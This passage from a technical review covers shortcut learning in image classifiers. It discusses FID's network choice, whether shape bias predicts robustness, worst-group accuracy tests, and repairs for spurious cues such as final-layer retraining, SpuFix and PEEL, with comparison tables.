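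Stein and colleagues then kept the distance formula and replaced the network. Heatmaps showed similar blind spots in a ConvNeXt trained with labels on a larger version of ImageNet, so a newer architecture and more classes didn't solve the problem. Scores based on DINOv2, a large transformer trained without labels on a large and varied collection, agreed much better with people's judgments, and the researchers recommend it as a replacement for Inception v3. SwAV, a ResNet-50 also trained without labels, did fairly poorly, so training without labels wasn't enough by itself. DINOv2 differs from Inception v3 in architecture, size, data and training method, and the comparison can't show which of these mattered most.

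Stein and colleagues mention texture bias as a known concern about ImageNet networks, but they didn't test whether it causes FID's errors. Their heatmaps more directly suggest that FID's network relies too heavily on ImageNet's objects. Among the other networks, CLIP responded mainly to a few main objects, such as the eyes and lips in a portrait, while two networks trained to fill in missing parts of images responded to textures and shapes across the whole picture. DINOv2 usually responded to both the main objects and the overall structure, which Stein and colleagues consider closest to what a judge of images should do.

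## Choosing, testing and repairing a pretrained network

The safer way to choose among the published versions of a network is to test each one on the target task, with separate scores for images in which a suspected cue is missing or misleading. Shape bias is a less safe basis for choosing, because the evidence doesn't show that the version with the highest shape bias copes best with unfamiliar images. Repeating the test after a repair shows whether the repair worked.

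### Shape bias as a guide to robustness

Geirhos and colleagues had linked a higher shape bias to greater robustness, but had studied only a few networks. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in training. They measured each network's accuracy on ordinary photographs, corrupted or unusually difficult photographs, sketches and other renditions, and adversarial examples. They calculated rank correlations between the networks' biases and these accuracies. A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings agree completely, −1 if one reverses the other, and 0 if they are unrelated.

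Shape bias had a strong negative correlation with accuracy on ordinary photographs. Part of this must come from adversarial training, which raises shape bias and lowers accuracy, because nearly a third of the 48 networks came from one series of adversarial training runs. Among the other networks, the only positive link was a moderate correlation with accuracy on sketches and renditions, which makes sense because these lack the usual textures. Individual networks show how loose the connection is:

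| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Ordinary photographs | Corrupted photographs | Sketches | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | 21% | 76.2% | 41.1% | 24.1% | 18.4% |
| PyTorch's newer recipe | 17% | 80.3% | 50.0% | 28.4% | 39.9% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix (heavy distortion of the training images) | 52% | 75.8% | 59.5% | 32.6% | 40.4% |
| Adversarial training, ε = 3 | 65% | 62.8% | 34.6% | 20.9% | 59.5% |
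| Stylized-ImageNet only | 81% | 60.2% | 39.8% | 30.1% | 12.3% |

PyTorch's newer weights have a lower shape bias than the original weights but do better on every test. The network with the highest shape bias is the easiest to attack. It also does slightly worse than the original weights on corrupted photographs, although Geirhos and colleagues had found it more robust on most of the distortions they tried.

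Frequency biases were no better as a general guide. Networks that kept more of their accuracy on low-pass images resisted attacks better, but across all 48 networks this had no meaningful correlation with the other three kinds of accuracy. Networks that could recognise something in high-pass images did better on everything except attacks. If using high frequencies were simply a defect, they should have done worse. But the effect levelled off quickly, and even the best network recognised only about 9% of the high-pass images. Networks that were disrupted by noise in a narrower band of frequencies did better on ordinary and corrupted photographs but worse under attack.

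The relation between shape bias and accuracy also depends on which networks one compares. Kim and colleagues measured shape bias on the usual hybrid images and found that ImageNet accuracy falls as shape bias rises when only the training varies, but increases with shape bias when only the architecture varies. On their own test, which scores shape and texture separately, the more accurate ResNet-50s were more sensitive to both.

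Unlike the evidence above, one earlier result directly measures how well a network works as a backbone. The best detection backbone in Geirhos and colleagues' experiments was a ResNet-50 that they had trained on stylized and ordinary images together and then fine-tuned on ordinary ones. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) reports a shape bias of 20.5% for that network and 21.4% for an ordinary ResNet-50, so anyone choosing between them by shape bias would have rejected the better backbone.

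### Separating stylised training from shape bias

Stylised training raises both shape bias and robustness to corrupted images. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) tested whether the first causes the second by looking for training images that would raise one without the other. They used edge maps, which are white outlines on black with no texture, edge maps painted in random styles, and half-and-half blends of the painted edge maps with the original photographs.

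The researchers trained a separate ResNet-18 on each kind of image for 20 ImageNet classes, then trained each network further on a mixture of those images and ordinary photographs. All the networks reached about 87% accuracy on ordinary photographs. The middle columns give counts of the networks' classifications of 100 hybrid images.

| Images added to training | Shape answers | Texture answers | Accuracy on corrupted photographs |
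|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Edge maps with painted styles | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylized photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6% |
| Painted edges blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

Training on edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers but slightly lowered accuracy on corrupted photographs. The blended images gave the best accuracy, with only a modest rise in shape answers. Results were similar for a ResNet-50, whose accuracy on corrupted photographs was 58.0% after ordinary training, 52.2% with edge maps, 78.2% with stylized photographs and 78.1% with blended images.

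Mummadi and colleagues conclude that stylised training helps because it varies the images' appearance, and that the higher shape bias is a by-product. One weakness is that, in the second stage of training, they gave stylised photographs the same weight as ordinary photographs but edge maps only a hundredth of it, to avoid harming accuracy. This may have held back the edge-map network. The low weight can't explain why painting styles onto the edges raised accuracy by almost ten points, since the painted edges had the same weight. Styles taken from other ImageNet photographs also worked nearly as well as paintings, so the training images don't need to look like art.

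### Suppressing cues on the target task

Because reliance on a cue varies so much between tasks, a user needs to measure it on images from the target task, using the final fine-tuned network. With labelled test images, the user can suppress one cue at a time and calculate relative accuracy, as Burgert and colleagues did. Repeating this at several strengths helps, as does including a control for damage caused by the alteration itself, such as grid lines without shuffling.

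Gavrikov and Keuper published a frequency filter that suits this test. They average relative accuracy over cutoffs of 10, 20, 30 and 40%. The filter applies each cutoff separately to the height and width of the spectrum, so a low-pass filter with a 30% cutoff keeps a central block of about 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of the frequencies. The corresponding high-pass filter removes only that 9%.

They also warn that some published comparisons are unreliable because different groups resized and cropped the test images differently. A comparison of two candidate networks should therefore use the same altered files for both.

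A low relative accuracy is a warning when the cue is likely to change in use, for example because another clinic has a different camera. It isn't necessarily a reason to reject the network, because the cue may be legitimate, like colour in skin lesions.

### Worst-group accuracy

A user who suspects a particular cue can test for it more directly by comparing the network's accuracy on images in which the cue points to the right class with its accuracy on images in which the cue points to the wrong one. Each combination of class and cue forms a group, and worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among these groups.

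Suppose two networks sort 1,000 photographs of cows and camels, and most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels on sand. (The numbers are invented.)

| Group | Photographs | Network A correct | Network B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 480 | 475 (99%) | 456 (95%) |
| Cows on sand | 20 | 10 (50%) | 18 (90%) |
| Camels on sand | 480 | 470 (98%) | 451 (94%) |
| Camels on grass | 20 | 12 (60%) | 18 (90%) |
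| All | 1,000 | 967 (96.7%) | 943 (94.3%) |

Network A has higher overall accuracy than network B, but its worst-group accuracy is 50%, compared with 90% for B. On a farm in a dry region, A could misclassify half the cows.

With only 20 photographs in a group, chance could easily move the result by ten percentage points or more, so it helps to collect extra images of rare combinations of animal and background. In Waterbirds, a standard test collection made by pasting birds onto land or water backgrounds, the smallest group has only 56 of the 4,795 training images. A gap between groups also doesn't prove that the background caused it. Cows on sand might be further from the camera, for instance. Pasting the same animals onto both backgrounds would help show whether the background is responsible.

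Each additional two-valued cue doubles the number of groups, so two classes and three such cues make 16 groups. Testing each cue separately avoids this growth but can miss failures, because a network may classify images correctly when either of two cues is misleading but fail when both are.

### Inspecting the units behind a class

Group tests can only find problems with cues someone has thought of. To find others, a user can look at what the network responds to. One way is to use the sparse final layer introduced by Wong and colleagues, which works with any deep network that ends in a linear layer.

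A person working at the speed of Neuhaus and colleagues' search for spurious directions could label a ten-class network in less than ten minutes. The generated images require an adversarially trained network. Without one, they say, the training images that activate a direction most strongly are in principle enough to identify a spurious cue, but it is harder to judge whether the cue alone would trigger the class.

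*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) applies a related approach to medical images. The method calculates how much each unit contributed to each answer, then groups images with similar contributions. A small cluster far from the others may contain images that the network classifies for an unusual reason. One such cluster consisted of images with pacemakers. Another test, using a ResNet-50 and the HyperKvasir collection, added a timestamp to images of the "disease" class to give the method a known cue to find.

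The two examples need different corrections. A timestamp gives no information about a patient's health, so a network should ignore it. A pacemaker is evidence of a heart condition, but a network that relies on it could miss patients who haven't had treatment yet. A clustering method can help a doctor notice the pacemaker, but someone with medical knowledge has to decide whether to remove its influence on the network.

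### Retraining the final layer

The simplest repair is meant for a network that already has the features it needs but gives too much weight to the wrong ones. Kirichenko and colleagues found evidence of this problem on Waterbirds. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on images in which the background always matched the bird, and its worst-group accuracy was 38.4%. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, that accuracy rose to 94%, so the network had good features for birds, but misleading backgrounds had outweighed them.

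Their repair, called deep feature reweighting, has four steps:

1. Train or fine-tune the network as usual.
2. Collect a small set of images with equal numbers from every group. They kept all the images in the smallest group and drew the same number at random from each of the others.
3. Run these images through the network and store the numbers it computes just before its final layer.
4. Discard the final layer and train a new one on the stored numbers, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero. They did this ten times with different random draws and averaged the weights.

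The table also includes GroupDRO, which retrains the whole network while giving more weight to the groups with the highest loss. In the CelebA task, the network has to recognise blond hair. The spurious cue is gender, because only 1% of the training images show blond men.

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
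| GroupDRO | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% |
| New final layer | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |

Retraining the final layer works about as well as GroupDRO and takes much less compute. It also needs fewer labels, because GroupDRO requires someone to label the cue in every training image. The user still has to know the cue in advance and find examples of every combination of cue and class. Average accuracy fell by about four points in both tasks, because background and gender had helped the network classify most images.

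The same repair had a smaller effect on texture bias. Training a new final layer on stylized images raised an ordinary ResNet-50's shape bias from 21.4% to 34.0% but lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 76.0% to 65.1%. Training the layer on both stylized and ordinary images gave a shape bias of 30.6% and an accuracy of 74.5%. Training the whole network on stylized images gives a shape bias of 81.4%, so the final layer accounts for only part of the preference for texture.

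Mummadi and colleagues found further signs that trained networks contain useful features they don't use. When they adjusted only the scaling and shifting of the responses inside a trained ResNet-18, leaving its filters unchanged, accuracy on blurred images rose from 43% to 77%. They made the adjustment using blurred images, so the result shows what the filters can support but doesn't test how the network would handle an unexpected distortion.

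Retraining only the final layer can't supply features that the rest of the network lacks. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) trained a ResNet-18 from scratch to tell cats from dogs in images with four artificial cues, such as a coloured border, that each matched the label 95% of the time. Its worst-group accuracy was 0%. Retraining the final layer on images with the cues randomised raised this to only 19.0%, while retraining the whole network raised it to 71.3%. In a similar experiment with birds and an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50, retraining the final layer reached 95.7% and retraining the whole network reached 98.2%. ImageNet contains many birds, so the pretrained network probably already had suitable features.

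### Subtracting the contribution of a spurious direction

Neuhaus and colleagues devised a repair, SpuFix, that needs no retraining at all. Their search had already split each class score into contributions α_l from separate directions and marked some of these as spurious. SpuFix subtracts the marked contributions whenever they are positive:

new score = old score − Σ_l max(α_l, 0), summed over the spurious directions of the class

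In an invented example, a photograph of a bee on a feeder scores 11 for "hummingbird" and 8 for "bee", and the feeder direction contributes 5 of the 11. Removing that contribution lowers the "hummingbird" score to 6, so the network classifies the photograph as "bee". The repair leaves negative contributions in place, because the absence of a feeder doesn't mean the same thing as its presence.

To repair a network other than the one they searched, Neuhaus and colleagues find the direction in that network whose strength varies most closely with α_l across the training images of the class. They report that the repair consistently reduced dependence on the spurious cues, even in transformers, with a negligible effect on test accuracy.

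A user who wants to predict ImageNet's own classes can apply the published list of directions without labelling anything. For a new task, someone has to repeat the search, because each direction depends on the final-layer weights of a particular class. The repair can also make the network miss objects that are present, which average accuracy may not reveal. For example, removing the feeder's contribution lowers the hummingbird score even when a hummingbird is at the feeder, so the network may miss a blurred or distant bird.

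### Repairs that make another shortcut worse

Zhiheng Li and colleagues, who discovered the watermark on ImageNet's cartons, found that repairing one shortcut can increase a network's reliance on another, which they called a Whac-A-Mole dilemma. Their test collection, UrbanCars, has two spurious cues, the background and a second object near the car. Alavi reproduced the problem on UrbanCars with Just Train Twice, a method that trains a network, then trains again with more weight on the training images it got wrong. This removed the accuracy gap due to the background but widened the gap due to the second object to 16.4 points.

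Alavi explains the effect by treating the network as a sum of evidence. Suppose the object contributes 3 points towards the correct class, and the background and a watermark contribute 2 and 4 points towards whichever class they indicate. (The numbers are invented.)

| Background | Watermark | Before repair | Background removed | Watermark removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Misleading | 3 + 2 − 4 = 1, right | 3 − 4 = −1, wrong | 3 + 2 = 5, right |
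| Misleading | Helpful | 3 − 2 + 4 = 5, right | 3 + 4 = 7, right | 3 − 2 = 1, right |
| Misleading | Misleading | 3 − 2 − 4 = −3, wrong | 3 − 4 = −1, wrong | 3 − 2 = 1, right |

Removing the background's influence makes the network do worse on the first group, because the background had been compensating for the misleading watermark. The network relies on the watermark as much as it did before. The worst total still improves, from −3 to −1. In this model, a network gets every group right once the object's contribution exceeds the sum of the remaining cues, so it makes sense to remove the strongest cue first.

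Real networks followed the same pattern in a version of Waterbirds with an added watermark. Randomising the background in training lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Randomising the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. Yet worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background randomised, to 85.8% with the watermark randomised and to 98.2% with both. A user who checked only one kind of misleading image could therefore mistake a useful repair for a harmful one, or the reverse.

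### What the user has to know beforehand

Alavi also compared several repairs of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 by worst-group accuracy. PEEL, Alavi's own method, retrains the network on edited images in which the suspected cue varies at random. MD-PEEL, a version of PEEL, looks for the cues automatically by comparing images that are difficult for the network with ones it classifies confidently, and can use other AI models to make the edits.

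| Method | What the user must supply | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Nothing extra | 74.1% | 20.0% | 44.8% |
| Just Train Twice | Cue labels for validation images | 80.6% | 71.2% | 49.8% |
| GroupDRO | Cue labels for all training images | 86.3% | 80.5% | 87.6% |
| New final layer | Cue labels for a small balanced set | 92.2% | 86.9% | 89.9% |
| ShortcutProbe | Class labels for validation images | 85.6% | 88.5% | 82.4% |
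| PEEL, exact edits | Edits that change only the cue | 94.0% | 94.1% | not possible |
| MD-PEEL, generated edits | No cue labels or list of suspected cues | 80.0% | 72.0% | 42.8% |

PEEL's lead comes from edits that are rarely available in practice. Waterbirds and UrbanCars images were assembled from separate parts, so Alavi could swap their backgrounds perfectly. Generated edits were much less effective, and only 14–43% of those that passed the automatic check actually changed the background. Edits that damage the object are a greater danger. In the watermark experiment, randomising only the background gave a worst-group accuracy of 93.4%, but this fell to 63.4% when 5% of the edits also swapped the bird without changing the label.

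Retraining the final layer is the most dependable option in the table for someone who can label the cue. ShortcutProbe does well without cue labels on these three collections, but on a fourth, Spawrious, it did no better than ordinary training. The figures also depend on how carefully each researcher tunes the competing methods. Just Train Twice scores 49.8% on CelebA in this table and 81.1% in the comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues, while final-layer retraining scores about the same in both.

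*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, reports that researchers rarely compare their repairs with similar ones and that the methods assume different prior knowledge. It also notes that the usual tests confirm only that a network avoids the known shortcut, which it may have replaced with an unknown one. The survey considers it unclear how to remove shortcuts effectively when a network is pretrained and then fine-tuned. A user who repairs a backbone before fine-tuning it should therefore rerun the group tests on the fine-tuned network.
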